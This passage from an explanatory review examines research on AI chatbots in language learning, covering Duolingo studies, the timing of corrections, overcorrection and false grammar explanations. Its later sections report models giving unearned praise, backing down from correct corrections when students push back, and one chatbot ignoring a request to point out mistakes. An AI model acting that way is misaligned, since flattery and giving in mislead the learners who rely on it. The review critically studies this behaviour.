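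"Significantly" has a narrow meaning here. Kittredge and colleagues reduced the six-point answers to "agree" or "disagree", and effectively tested whether more than half of the learners who disagreed at first agreed a month later. The change among new users was still large. As an illustration, 40 of 100 new users might doubt their ability at the start. If 70% of them gained confidence and 5% of the others lost it, which is typical of the reported ranges, the number who felt confident would rise from 60 to 85.

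However, there was no comparison group, so nobody knows how many of the learners who started with doubts would have become confident after a month of ordinary lessons. The learners used Duolingo for about half an hour a day, or some 16 hours in total, and spent much of that time on regular exercises. People who did more Roleplays did not become more confident than people who did fewer. Existing subscribers may have gained less because the novelty had worn off, or because the features had already raised their confidence as much as they could.

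Learners can also misjudge their own progress. In González-Fernández and de la Viña's study, 60% of the Duolingo users said listening was the skill they had improved most, though it was the one in which they gained least.

The studies of Video Call did test speaking. Duolingo summarises three of them in a blog post, and a second post gives more detail about the one with beginners. The table lists them with the confidence study.

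| Learners | Number | Comparison | Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing subscribers, French or Spanish | 153 | Themselves a month earlier | Confidence | Rise on 1 of 7 statements |
| New users, French or Spanish | 232 | Themselves a month earlier | Confidence | Rise on 6 of 7 statements |
| Beginners, French or Spanish | Not stated | Learners who made no calls | Translating phrases aloud | Callers higher; size not stated |
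| Early intermediate, Spanish | Not stated | Regular lessons only | Speaking (test not named) and confidence | Callers improved more; size not stated |
| Japanese speakers, intermediate English | Not stated | Regular lessons only | Standardised speaking test | Callers improved more; size not stated |

In these posts, Duolingo does not state how many learners took part in any of the Video Call studies, whether it assigned them to groups at random, or how large the differences were.

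The beginners' study is the weakest evidence that conversation helps. The calls were with Falstaff, a bear who acts more like a coach than a conversation partner, suggesting phrases and translations and giving feedback as the learner speaks. Afterwards, learners read phrases in English and said them in French or Spanish. Duolingo notes that these included phrases practised with Falstaff. Both groups had just finished the same units of the course, so the result shows that rehearsing phrases aloud makes them easier to say. This is useful to a beginner, but rehearsing with a tape recorder would probably help in the same way.

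The Japanese study is the strongest of the three because it used a standardised test that Duolingo had not built around its own lessons. The calls were open-ended conversations with Lily. The callers used Video Call at least twice a day for a month, which weakens the comparison because people who manage that are likely to be keener than average. If Duolingo asked learners to call that often, the less committed would probably also have dropped out. In the confidence study, 40% of existing subscribers failed to meet the usage requirements.

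The other weakness is that the comparison group used the free version of Duolingo, as Kim and colleagues note, citing a fuller company report on the Japanese study. If the callers had a paid subscription, they may also have had benefits such as no adverts and no limit on mistakes, which make it easier to practise for longer. The better speaking scores are encouraging, but the conversation itself may not have produced them.

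### What a fair test needs

Equal practice time is the easiest requirement to get wrong. If the callers do the same daily lessons as the other group plus ten minutes of calls, the extra practice alone could explain their lead. A fair test would replace ten minutes of their lessons with calls.

The comparison group should also speak. The meta-analyses found that learners gain most on tests in the mode they practised, so a group that talks for a month should beat a group that taps and types on a speaking test, even if conversation adds nothing. A third group could spend its ten minutes reading or repeating scripted sentences aloud. If the callers beat that group, the advantage would come from having to find their own words and respond to a partner. Scripted speaking could be hard to beat, since students in the Japanese robot study who drilled fixed lines made fewer errors than students who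 had lessons with human tutors.

Researchers can't make people use an app, so they would offer the calls to a random half of the volunteers. They would test everyone at the end, including those who made one call and gave up, which would avoid the unequal losses of participants in the South Korean trial.

The final test should differ from both kinds of practice. It could be a conversation with an unfamiliar person on a topic that neither group had studied, scored by raters who do not know which group each learner was in. General proficiency tests also favour neither group, but they can miss small gains among beginners, which is why Kim and colleagues wrote their own.

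Such a trial also has to be large, because replacing some exercises with conversation is likely to produce a smaller gain than adding extra practice. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, a trial needs about 390 learners in each group at the final test. Most university teams can't reach that number, but Duolingo has around 40 million active users a month, according to the University of Sheffield.

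None of the Duolingo studies described here meets all these requirements. The trials of Elsa AI and SpeakAI do not settle the question either, because they compared the apps with pair work and other speaking activities, not with the scripted exercises of a conventional app.

### Who runs the studies

Duolingo employees wrote the confidence study and co-wrote the Spanish one, and the company paid for both classroom comparisons. *Can You Really Learn a Language Using Babbel?*, an interview about the Babbel study, names Lesson Nine GmbH, the company behind the app, as the study's funder. According to The PIE News, one of the study's authors was Babbel's senior communications manager.

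A company's involvement can affect which questions researchers ask, which groups they compare, and which results become public, even if the data are accurate. A company that sells conversation practice has little reason to test it against an equally long session of its own free exercises, because either result could make one of its products look bad.

Peer review helps with some of this. The journal article on confidence gives the number of learners, the dropout rates and every regression result, and acknowledges that the study did not measure learning. The blog posts on Video Call give no equivalent figures. Smith and colleagues even criticise an earlier Duolingo study, which their co-author Jiang led, for testing only reading and listening and for having no pre-test. Reviewers can ask for missing numbers, but they cannot add a control group to a finished study or insist on seeing studies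 that a company never submitted.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2021) state clearly at the outset of their in-house report, *Finishing half of B1 on Duolingo comparable to five university semesters*, that they tested 340 learners who had little or no previous knowledge of the language and used no other learning tool. The report's main limitation is that all of them had already completed a large part of the course, so it cannot show how many beginners get that far.

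Duolingo's advertising can also differ from the research in its details. In an overview of its research, Duolingo states that over 90% of learners who used its AI tools for a month felt prepared to use their new language in real life. In the article by Kittredge and colleagues, most of the figures above 90% for all learners come from a different question, which asked whether the features had helped them learn. The overview also describes a study of English learners in Colombia as independent, but Kim and colleagues' reference list shows that it appeared in Duolingo's own series of research reports.

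Research without company involvement has its own biases. Loewen and colleagues, who were the learners in their own study, acknowledge that they knew they were testing Duolingo's effectiveness and were less motivated than people who choose to learn Turkish. Company-funded research, on the other hand, found that classes were better for listening, and the company acted on that finding.

Independent replication can correct problems that peer review cannot, because outside researchers choose their own comparison and gain nothing from a favourable result. But they cannot easily give a feature to a random half of an app's users, and they often lack reliable records of how long people practised. The most convincing arrangement would be for Duolingo to provide the random assignment and usage data, and for outside researchers to publish their plan in advance, run the speaking tests and report the result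 whatever it is.

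## When to correct: a trial of immediate and delayed feedback

A developer who adds conversation to a language app has to decide whether the program should correct a learner's mistakes immediately, at the end or not at all. The meta-analyses did not settle whether correction helps. In *Personalized language learning with an LLM chatbot*, M. Kamelabad, Turano and colleagues (2026) tested its timing by giving two groups the same chatbot and the same kinds of correction at different times.

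### Why teachers and theorists disagree

Handbooks for language teachers recommend correcting errors at once when learners are practising accuracy, but noting them and going through them afterwards when learners are practising fluency, because interruptions break the flow of speech. Constant correction may also make learners less willing to try a sentence they are unsure of. According to some psychological theories, a person struggling to express a meaning also has little attention to spare for grammar.

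Most theories of language learning favour immediate correction. Li, Zhu and Ellis (2016), in *The Effects of the Timing of Corrective Feedback*, explain that a learner who has just made an error still has the intended meaning in mind and can compare the error with the correction. They tested this with 120 Chinese pupils aged 13 to 15 who knew almost nothing of the English past passive ("was arrested"). Three of the four groups heard two stories, practised them in pairs and retold them to the class. If a pupil in the immediate group said "The driver was arrest", the teacher repeated it with the error stressed, waited three to five seconds, and supplied the right form if the pupil could not. In the delayed group, the teacher quoted the faulty sentences back after both stories.

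| Average score out of 30 on a written grammar test | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction during the stories | 1.9 | 9.4 | 6.9 |
| Correction after both stories | 1.3 | 8.7 | 3.8 |
| Stories without correction | 1.3 | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| No stories | 1.7 | 2.5 | 2.2 |

Two weeks later, only the immediate group was still significantly ahead of the pupils who had done no stories. Its lead over the delayed group, 0.39 standard deviations, was not significant. Neither kind of correction had a detectable effect on a second test, in which pupils had to repeat spoken sentences in correct English under time pressure.

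Li, Zhu and Ellis think immediate correction helped because pupils could use the right form in their next sentence. A later experiment fits this explanation. *What Is the Ideal Time to Provide Corrective Feedback?* (Li, Li and Qian, 2025) compared correcting learners between tasks with correcting them after the last task. FORRT's database of replications records an advantage for correction between tasks on an immediate test of grammar knowledge.

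Results from other experiments are less clear. *The timing of corrective feedback in second language learning* (Li, Ou and Lee, 2025) concludes that correction during a communicative task generally teaches more than correction afterwards, but three of the experiments it reviews found no advantage. Delay may also matter less if learners can revisit the original context. In *The relative effectiveness of immediate and delayed corrective feedback* (Canals, Granena and colleagues, 2021), one group watched recordings of their own video chats a day later, with spoken corrections added. These learners did not differ significantly from those who were corrected during the chat.

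Learners mostly say they like immediate correction, while only 40% of the teachers in six surveys agreed with it. However, in one study that Li, Ou and Lee describe, teachers said they did not favour immediate correction but gave two thirds of their corrections immediately.

### One wrong verb in a written chat

M. Kamelabad and colleagues recruited 66 undergraduates in subjects such as computer science and economics. Nearly all of those who finished spoke Czech as their first language, and most rated their English at B1 or B2. Their English teacher assigned the chatbot as compulsory extra practice. The practice consisted of 12 written sessions over four weeks, although the abstract describes it as lasting a semester. Each session ended once the student had typed 1,000 characters, or roughly 180 words, so each student wrote about 2,200 words in total.

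The chatbot, called Alex, ran on a GPT-3 model from late 2022. A separate program checked the grammar. Suppose a student types, "Last summer I work in a hotel near the sea." The program writes a corrected version, compares the two, and stores the change from "work" to "worked" as a tense error. It ignores some categories of error, such as punctuation. If a message contains several errors, it corrects only the first, to avoid overloading the student.

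The software then picks one of three formats at random. It shows the whole corrected sentence with the correction in green, highlights "work" in red without giving the answer, or does both.

A student in the immediate group sees the correction straight away, followed by Alex's next message, perhaps "Was the hotel busy?" A student in the delayed group sees only the question about the hotel. The correction appears after the conversation, in a report on all the errors the program picked out. The student can open the report only once.

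### How much grammar the students learned

Students took no grammar test at the start. After the last session, each student received 25 sentences from their own chats, about 15 of which contained errors, and had to find and fix the mistakes. M. Kamelabad and colleagues reason that a student who made an error did not know the correct form at the time, so the original error serves as a kind of pre-test. This is only partly true, because people also mistype and forget rules they know. A student who wrote "work" in a hurry might spot the mistake a month later without having learned anything.

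The students fixed an average of only 2.6 of the 15 errors, with 3.1 in the immediate group and 2.2 in the delayed group. The difference of about one error, or 0.37 standard deviations, was not significant. Error counts during the sessions also showed no effect of timing, but these counts are hard to compare because the topic changed every week.

With scores this low, the test could hardly show a difference between the groups. Many students must have scored close to zero, and a student who had learned a little would look much like one who had learned nothing. The trial also had no group without corrections, so even the 2.6 can't be credited to the chatbot. Yet 39 of the 54 students who finished believed they had learned some English from it.

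### What a sample of 66 can detect

Only 54 of the 66 students finished, 24 in the immediate group and 30 in the delayed group. With groups of that size, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 0.78 standard deviations. That is larger than the average effect of chatbot practice in the meta-analyses, and the effect of timing alone is probably much smaller, since both groups practised equally and got the same kinds of correction. Even if all 66 had stayed, the detectable difference would have been about 0.7.

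If the true difference were 0.37, as measured in this trial, only about one in four trials this small would find a significant result. Detecting it reliably would take around 115 students in each group. Immediate correction had an advantage of about the same size in the Chinese classrooms after two weeks, so the trial may well have missed a real effect.

The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.9, so interrupting a written chat with corrections is unlikely to do serious harm to grammar learning. M. Kamelabad and colleagues report a p-value of 0.092, which matches a one-sided test for an advantage of immediate correction. A two-sided test gives about 0.18.

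### Opinions of the chatbot, and who dropped out

The clearer result was in students' opinions of chatbots. Students rated how effective chatbots are for language learning and ranked them against other aids, such as books and games, and the researchers averaged the two scores on a scale from 1 to 7. The groups had similar scores at the start, but at the end the immediate group averaged 3.65 and the delayed group 3.08, a difference that was barely statistically significant (p = 0.0495).

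M. Kamelabad and colleagues take this as a preference for immediate correction. But each student experienced only one timing, so the scores reflect students' opinions of chatbots, not a choice between two kinds of correction. The figures are also hard to reconcile, because the reported gains of 1.48 for the immediate group and 0.43 for the delayed group would put their starting averages about half a point apart. With a p-value so close to the significance threshold, the finding needs repeating before anyone designs a product around it.

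Dropout provides little evidence about the effect of feedback timing. Of the 12 students missing from the analysis, seven stopped before the regular sessions began and one was excluded for pasting in copied text. Three of the other four were in the immediate-feedback group and had completed 9 to 11 of the 12 sessions. The fourth was in the delayed-feedback group and stopped after four sessions.

The trial also did not test the main worry about interruptions, that learners will say less, because the course required students to take part and every student had to write the same number of characters. In a voluntary app, a learner who finds corrections annoying can write shorter messages or stop using it. Corrections are also easier to handle in typing than in speech, because a student can read them at their own pace and nobody is waiting for an answer.

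### Hearing the correction in one's own voice

*AI Twin* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a program designed to correct learners' speech without making them feel corrected. It restates the learner's sentence in better English, in a copy of the learner's own voice. The design draws on the psychologist Zoltán Dörnyei's idea of the "Ideal L2 Self", a person's image of themselves as a fluent speaker, which is supposed to motivate them to close the gap between that image and their current speech.

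The learner first records about 30 seconds of speech, from which a commercial service clones the voice. In conversation, software transcribes each sentence and a language model rewrites it, with instructions to change only what is wrong or unnatural. A learner who says "Last summer I work in a hotel near the sea" then hears the cloned voice say "Last summer I worked in a hotel near the sea." The conversation partner, another language model, replies to the improved sentence with a question about whether the hotel was busy.

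The partner never receives the learner's mistake, which keeps the conversation going but gives the learner even less practice in repairing misunderstandings than an ordinary chatbot would.

When learners recorded themselves in English, the cloned voice often had their accent, and an earlier version based on a native speaker's voice sounded too fluent to be recognisable. Park and colleagues write that they solved these problems by having learners record in their first language. But they also report that participants in the experiment read an English text aloud, so it is unclear how fluent the cloned voices sounded.

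Twenty Korean adults tried three versions in random order in a single session of about an hour. One was *AI Twin*, and another gave the same kind of restatement in a neutral American voice. The third showed written feedback in Korean, which for the hotel sentence might explain that "last summer" calls for the past tense. Participants did tasks such as ordering coffee or booking a restaurant table, and afterwards rated their engagement on six-point scales.

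| Average engagement (1 to 6) | Written correction | Restatement, neutral voice | Restatement, own voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional: enjoyment, lack of anxiety | 4.03 | 4.77 | 4.83 |
| Cognitive: mental effort, confidence in the task | 4.69 | 4.66 | 4.79 |
| Behavioural: attention, persistence | 4.48 | 4.55 | 4.60 |

Only the emotional ratings differed significantly, with both restating versions scoring higher than written correction. One participant said the written version "really hurt my feelings". Using the learner's own voice made no significant difference to any of the three ratings, although 13 of the 20 participants found that version the most motivating. Novelty may explain part of this preference, since few people have heard a copy of themselves speaking better English, and one participant reported listening to the voice more than to the words.

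The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of restating a sentence, because the written version also replaced listening with reading and English with Korean. A participant who found the written version disruptive may have objected to the amount of text. Spoken explicit correction ("You should say 'worked'") would have been a closer match.

Park and colleagues did not test learning. Nine participants said they learned most from written correction, and nine said they learned most from *AI Twin*. Participants also reported taking part more carefully with written correction than with *AI Twin* (4.15 versus 3.40). Of the five participants at levels A1 and A2, only one preferred *AI Twin*.

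### What the learner does with "worked"

In *AI Twin*, the correction from "work in" to "worked in" is only a "t" sound. Like a recast, it is easy to miss, and one participant was "a little confused about exactly what was wrong". This is a concern because *Implicit and Explicit Corrective Feedback and the Acquisition of L2 Grammar* (Ellis, Loewen and Erlam, 2006), a study with human partners, found that explaining the rule for the same past-tense "-ed" ending led to better results on later tests than recasts did.

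In the written chat, the correction is much harder to miss, but the learner can still read it and move on. Neither program requires the learner to produce "worked". The teacher in the Chinese classroom asked for this by repeating the faulty sentence and waiting. A chatbot could do the same by replying "Last summer you *work* in a hotel?" and waiting for the learner to try again before asking its next question. M. Kamelabad and colleagues suggest that their two groups may have learned equally little because neither had to use the corrected forms.

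That explanation is plausible, but making learners correct themselves has not always been more effective with human teachers either. Mifka Profozic (2023), in *Effects of Form Focused Practice and Feedback*, compared prompts with recasts for the past tense in Italian and Bosnian schools and found neither superior. Oral scores rose steadily in all the groups, which suggests that practice was the main cause.

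Park and colleagues suggest combining restatements during the conversation with explicit explanations afterwards, and one of their participants asked for a button to reveal the explanation. Either approach would fit the advice on fluency in teachers' handbooks. For written chat, a short, immediate correction is a reasonable default, since learners seem to like it and no trial here shows that they learn more from delayed correction. For speech, the case for interrupting learners to correct them is weaker, because neither study measured how corrections affect how much learners say.

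## Wrong corrections, missed errors and unearned praise

The timing of a correction matters little if the correction is wrong. These invented examples illustrate four ways a chatbot's feedback can mislead a learner.

| Problem | Learner's sentence | Misleading feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Overcorrection | "My sister is keen on football." | "Better: 'My sister is passionate about football.'" |
| False explanation | "She has called me yesterday." | "Say 'She called me', because we use the past simple for short actions." |
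| Missed error | "I live here since three years." | "Three years, wow! What do you like about the city?" |
| Unearned praise | "Yesterday I go market buy fish." | "Excellent! Your English is very natural." |

The first sentence needed no change. The correction to the second is right, but the explanation is wrong. English uses the past simple with a finished time such as "yesterday", however long the action lasted. A learner who believes the explanation may go on to write "I have worked in Rome from 2010 to 2015", because five years is not a short time.

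### Precision and recall

Researchers test an automatic corrector by having people correct a set of learners' texts and comparing the program's changes with theirs. Precision is the share of the program's changes that match the human corrections, and recall is the share of the human corrections that the program also made.

| | Cautious program | Eager program |
|---|---|---|
| Changes made | 12 | 32 |
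| Changes that fix an error | 10 | 16 |
| Precision | 10 / 12 = 83% | 16 / 32 = 50% |
| Recall | 10 / 20 = 50% | 16 / 20 = 80% |

The cautious program misses ten errors but makes only two needless changes. The eager one misses four, but half of its corrections are unnecessary, and learners can't tell which. Researchers often combine missed errors and needless changes into a score called F0.5, which gives precision more weight. The cautious program scores 74 out of 100 and the eager one 54.

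### Correcting too much

Large language models tend to overcorrect. Karpo and Chernodub (2026), in *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, tested seven models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1-Pro, on 4,477 sentences from English essays. When simply asked to fix all grammar and spelling errors, the models caught many but also swapped in synonyms and polished the style. More detailed instructions reduced these changes, as the results for Gemini show. The approximate figures are calculated from the published precision and F0.5 scores.

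| Instructions to Gemini 3.1-Pro | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Fix all errors, one sentence at a time | 53% | about 74% |
| Make minimal changes, with a list of error types and examples, 15 sentences at a time | 74% | 68% |
| A refined version of the detailed instructions, 15 sentences at a time | 82% | about 66% |

With the plain request, nearly half of Gemini's changes did not match the human corrections. These changes did not necessarily introduce mistakes. For example, if the human correctors left "keen on" alone, the scoring counts changing it to "passionate about" as wrong, though both are good English. Such a change still misleads the learner, because it implies that "keen on" was an error.

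The best result is an F0.5 of 78, close to that of the best single model trained specifically for the task. In 2023, GPT-3.5 scored 38 on the same test, and GPT-4o later scored 59. Conversation practice may not benefit fully from this progress, because part of the improvement came from giving the models many sentences at once, whereas a chatbot usually corrects one message at a time. Gemini left 34% of sentences unchanged when it received them singly and 51% when it received 120 together. Karpo and Chernodub suspect that a model with more text to process has less capacity left for polishing, but they did not test this. A learner who types "correct my English" is also giving the chatbot only a simple prompt.

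*When Less is More*, a blog post from CASS, a language research centre at Lancaster University, illustrates the harm of overcorrection with the sentence "I enjoy to watch movies". A teacher would change "to watch" to "watching". A chatbot may rewrite the whole sentence in more idiomatic English, which hides the mistake the learner needed to notice. The post's author, the English teacher J. P. Sumner, and a colleague tried to stop GPT-4o from overcorrecting 1,000 short essays by Korean learners. Careful instructions did not work, but retraining the model on about 500 examples of minimal corrections largely did. Karpo and Chernodub had much more success with instructions alone, probably in part because their models were newer.

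### Languages other than English

Correction is less reliable in many languages other than English. *Introducing OmniGEC* (2025) describes a contest in twelve European languages where entrants scored relatively low in languages with less available data. All the teams used one English instruction for every language, which may have lowered their scores. *Exploring the Feasibility of Multilingual Grammatical Error Correction with a Single LLM* (Wisniewski, Solarski and Nowakowski, 2025) tests 17 small models on English, German, Italian and Swedish, and lists only six that improved the grammar in all four.

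Grammar correction can be poor even for languages with hundreds of millions of speakers. For Arabic, *Evaluating large language models’ Arabic grammar error corrections and explanations* reports a precision of 45% for GPT-4o even after special training, and less than 30% for Gemini and Llama. These figures are not directly comparable with Karpo and Chernodub's because the scoring methods differ. De, Kumar and Arun Prakash A describe correction as still challenging for most Indian languages, which have complex word forms and few resources for training models.

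In *Evaluating GPT-generated feedback for beginning-level Spanish writing*, Miller De Rutté and Correa (2026) customised a 2023 version of ChatGPT to assess beginner (A1) students' descriptions of a mural. One student correctly wrote "La motocicleta es negra" ("The motorcycle is black"), but the program cited this sentence when advising the student to watch noun-adjective agreement. It also missed the error in another student's "Los hombres son viejo", where the adjective should be the plural *viejos*. The program ran on GPT-3.5, which is long out of date, so newer models should make such mistakes less often.

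### A right correction with a wrong reason

An explanation is harder to score than a correction, because there are many acceptable ways to explain a rule. In *Grammar Concept Annotation at Scale*, Celikik, Peleteiro Ramallo and Morales (2026) had people check explanations of errors in English lessons on Preply, the tutoring platform where the researchers work. About 95% were acceptable, whether they came from GPT-5.4 or from two much smaller models that the company had trained. If that rate held in chatbot practice, a learner who read ten explanations a session, three times a week for ten weeks, would see about 15 unacceptable ones out of 300. Some might be unclear rather than false.

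Having another model check the explanations is not enough. GPT-5.5 accepted 99% of GPT-5.4's explanations, more than the human reviewers did. *Reading.help* (2025) reported a similar result for grammar explanations written for people reading English as a foreign language. Human experts judged 10% of them invalid, but GPT-4o judged only 4% invalid.

Asking a chatbot whether it is sure of a correction may not help much. Dunn and Eida (2025), in *LLMs Learn Constructions That Humans Do Not Know*, found that language models treat some patterns as distinct grammatical constructions when people do not. When they simulated a linguist testing whether these invented constructions existed, the models' behaviour overwhelmingly confirmed them. The experiment did not involve learners, but it suggests that a model can produce consistent evidence for a rule that does not exist.

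False explanations are also hard to spot because they sound like true ones. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) tested LLMs on statistics exams and found some explanations that were convincing but wrong, and others that were incomplete in ways a student could easily overlook. Grammar explanations probably pose the same problem, since learners who ask for a reason usually don't know it.

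### Letting errors pass

Correcting a learner's verb endings can interrupt a conversation about their weekend, so a conversation partner has a reason to ignore mistakes. Developers sometimes tell agents to do this. *Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning* (2025) instructs its model not to pick on small mistakes and to give a corrected version only after a really big one. Beginners who make an error in every sentence may need that restraint.

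In other cases the chatbot ignores a request for corrections. *AI Conversational Tutors in Foreign Language Learning* (2025) tested the voice versions of ChatGPT and Gemini by telling each to comment on a learner's mistakes. ChatGPT did so, but Gemini continued the conversation without commenting on them. The test consisted of one conversation with each chatbot, and the models have since changed.

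For *Human-AI Interaction in Language Acquisition*, Lytvyn practised German with ChatGPT's voice mode in 30 sessions of about 45 minutes, alongside a textbook. Lytvyn's score on a placement test rose from 56% to 92%, but Lytvyn noted in a journal that ChatGPT rarely corrected mistakes unless asked. It would answer a faulty sentence with "That's great!" or with a correct rephrasing. Even Lytvyn, an experienced language teacher, saw these recasts as a lack of correction. According to *Clause Encounters of the Third Kind* (2026), language models typically respond to errors by immediately reformulating the sentence, often without explaining the error or giving learners a chance to fix it themselves.

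Even a program dedicated to finding errors misses many. The Preply system reads lesson transcripts and labels each use of 34 grammar points as right or wrong. It found 56% of the errors that human annotators had marked in a sample of ordinary lesson speech, and 69% in a collection with more errors. The criterion was strict, requiring the program to name the right grammar point and mark exactly the same words as the annotators. For correct and incorrect uses combined, Preply's specially trained model had a recall of 85% on the ordinary sample, compared with 76% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 63% for GPT-5.4.

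Learners get no correction on structures they avoid using. Someone unsure of the conditional can talk about winning the lottery in simple sentences ("I want a house. I buy it for my mother.") and get no comment on the missing conditional. *Clause Encounters* traces this point to a 1974 study by Jacquelyn Schachter, who showed that learners may avoid structures they find difficult. A teacher who knows the syllabus can ask a question that requires the conditional, and a chatbot can do the same if its instructions name the target structure.

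### Praise that learners have not earned

Meng (2026), in *Customizing ChatGPT for Second Language Speaking Practice*, compared ChatGPT's standard voice mode, which turned speech into text before replying, with its advanced mode, which worked with sound directly. Meng used each with and without instructions to act as an encouraging language tutor. All four versions followed the format of an IELTS speaking test and received nearly the same answers. Meng sorted the sentences in their replies by purpose.

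Without the tutoring instructions, neither version corrected any errors. In the standard version, 69% of the response consisted of summaries, advice and inferences about what the speaker had said. The instructions changed the balance considerably.

| Share of the customised version's response | Standard | Advanced |
|---|---|---|
| Content, such as summaries and advice | 23% | 40% |
| Emotional support, such as praise and reassurance | 42.2% | 41.5% |
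| Corrective feedback | 22% | 7.7% |

Meng calls the customised versions more balanced, and they were more useful than versions that corrected nothing. But the advanced version gave more than five times as much emotional support as correction, and the standard version about twice as much. Meng had asked for praise and encouragement, so the result shows how readily ChatGPT followed that request, not how much it praises people by default. The study was a pilot with a single researcher, who did not assess whether the praise was deserved or the corrections were accurate.

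*Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) measures excessive praise by comparing the praise in a response with the amount warranted by the quality of the person's contribution and the ability expected of them. "Great sentence!" may suit a beginner who has just managed a first past tense but would be excessive for a B2 learner. By this measure, 12% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's responses contained excessive praise, as did 15% of GPT-5.4's and 32% of DeepSeek V4 Flash's.

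The rate of excessive praise depended heavily on the subject. For Claude it was 0.3% in chemistry, where answers are right or wrong, and 42% in moral reasoning, where quality is a matter of judgement. Vennemeyer and colleagues did not test language practice. Small talk may be closer to moral reasoning because it has no right answer, although its grammar can be right or wrong. Two experienced American schoolteachers agreed only moderately with each other about which praise was excessive, and less with the researchers.

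Learners may not notice when a chatbot endorses their mistakes. In an experiment by Anderson and colleagues (2025), people solved problems with two chatbots, one that endorsed their misconceptions and one that corrected them. About 71% did not notice the flattery, and they rated the two chatbots as equally helpful.

A chatbot can also correct an error and then back down. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) tests this with students' misconceptions in six subjects, including mathematics and biology. GPT-5.2 gave way more often when a student cited class notes or pleaded not to be told they were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more vulnerable when the student defended the mistake with advanced terms that did not apply. A language learner might put similar pressure on a chatbot by saying, "My teacher told me 'I enjoy to watch' is fine." Kasneci and Kasneci accept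 that blunt correction can discourage people and that a tutor should sometimes defer to a teacher's conventions, but they argue that a tutor can be kind without endorsing the error.

Praise comes from design choices as much as from the models' habits. The practice partners in *Practicing a Second Language Without Fear* (2025) are instructed to be supportive and use "positive affirmations" when they correct. The Spanish program, by contrast, was too strict. Although instructed to balance criticism with encouragement, it gave lower marks than the two teachers and gave none of the 25 texts full marks. Research that Vennemeyer and colleagues cite links praise for effort to persistence, and praise for the person to a sense of self-worth that depends on success. So "You found the right past tense that time" is probably better than "You're a natural", if the tense was right.

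### Drifting away from the learner's level

A chatbot can give a learner wrong feedback, and it can also write at the wrong level. If Krashen was right that people learn from messages slightly beyond their level, a chatbot that starts at A1 and drifts into harder language soon stops being useful to a beginner.

Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan (2025), in *Alignment Drift in CEFR-prompted LLMs for Interactive Spanish Tutoring*, instructed four small, openly available models to tutor in Spanish at A1, B1 or C1, and described what a learner at that level can do. Each model played both tutor and student, with separate chat histories, in 30 nine-turn conversations per level, or 360 in all. The student opened every conversation with "Hola". The researchers measured the readability, length, sentence structure and predictability of the tutor's messages.

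The instructions worked at first. Average scores ranged from about 70 to 110 on a readability scale where higher scores mean easier text. Compared with A1 messages, B1 messages scored 4 to 9 points lower and C1 messages 12 to 17 points lower. But as the conversations went on, messages at all levels generally became longer and harder to read, and the differences between levels shrank. Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan call this alignment drift and conclude that instructions alone are too brittle for long conversations.

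The drift may have come partly from the simulated student, which had no instructions to write like a beginner. If it answered in fluent Spanish, the tutor may have adapted to it, whereas a real A1 learner would keep writing short, faulty sentences. The readability formulas were also designed for longer texts. Even the C1 messages were about as easy as texts for Spanish schoolchildren, so they may have been too easy for advanced learners. The models had 7 to 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest commercial models, which may stay at a given level more reliably.

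Some drift is easy to see. Gemma and Llama sometimes added English translations for A1 learners, and Qwen occasionally switched to Chinese. The researchers had the models regenerate those messages, so the measurements exclude them. A developer could also check for such messages and regenerate them before the learner sees them.

### Who notices a mistake, and whether it sticks

The learners who most need corrections are the least able to judge whether they are right. *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (Stevens News, 2025) describes a test of how well people catch a chatbot's errors. Tiffany Li and colleagues planted factual errors in the answers of a chatbot they had built to teach introductory statistics. The 177 participants had an online textbook and a search engine, and earned a small bonus for reporting problems. On average, they had about a 15% chance of reporting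 an error. Those who met errors got 25% to 30% of the related practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for a group whose chatbot made none.

People who trusted the chatbot less reported more of its errors. Accuracy fell more among people with little prior knowledge of statistics, and non-native English speakers reported fewer errors. Language learners who get explanations in the language they are learning have both disadvantages. But they can compare a correction with what they hear and read elsewhere, which is harder to do with a statistical formula.

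Students can notice an AI tutor's mistake and still forgive it. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026) compares computer science students' experiences with tutors they believed to be human or AI. One student realised that the AI tutor had accepted a wrong answer and called this "expected", since AI "doesn't remember a lot". This did no harm because the student knew the right answer, but in language practice the risk comes from mistakes that learners don't notice.

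None of the studies described here measured whether learners picked up a language error from a chatbot and kept it. The study by Li and colleagues was about statistics, and its figures come from the practice session itself. Miller De Rutté and Correa had planned to let students revise their texts using the program's feedback, but found the feedback so unreliable that they considered this unethical. A trial could give learners wrong corrections on one minor structure, test them on it some weeks later and then teach them the right form.

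Evidence from other studies suggests that learners seldom remember a single wrong correction. In the trial of immediate and delayed feedback, students could later fix few of their own errors even after mostly sensible corrections, and there is little reason to expect wrong corrections to be more memorable. It is more dangerous for a chatbot to repeat a false rule in every session, or to regularly accept an error such as "since three years", which the learner then has no reason to stop making.

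### Mistakes by teachers and classmates

Human partners give learners imperfect feedback too. The teachers in Swain's recordings left most grammatical errors uncorrected. Classmates also expose each other to errors. In the spot-the-difference study, about 20% of the German forms that learners used with a classmate were wrong. Large language models make far fewer grammatical mistakes in their own German, which is an advantage for a learner who copies their phrases.

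Teachers also disagree about quality. When Miller De Rutté and Correa scored the 25 Spanish texts independently, their scores had a correlation of 0.74, where 1 means perfect agreement on the ranking. The correlation rose to 0.96 after they discussed the scores and rescored the difficult texts. The program's scores had a correlation of at most 0.62 with theirs. Three identical versions of the program, run at different times, gave average scores of 2.96, 3.08 and 3.12 out of 5.

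Human tutors may also be better at correcting their own mistakes. One tutor in the computer science study marked a right answer as wrong, realised it almost at once and took it back. However, none of these studies gave teachers the same correction test as the models, so they do not show whose corrections are more accurate. A teacher with 25 pupils could not correct every sentence anyway. For learners who would otherwise get no feedback, a chatbot that finds half their errors could still be an improvement, provided it raises few false alarms.

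### Regional and informal usage

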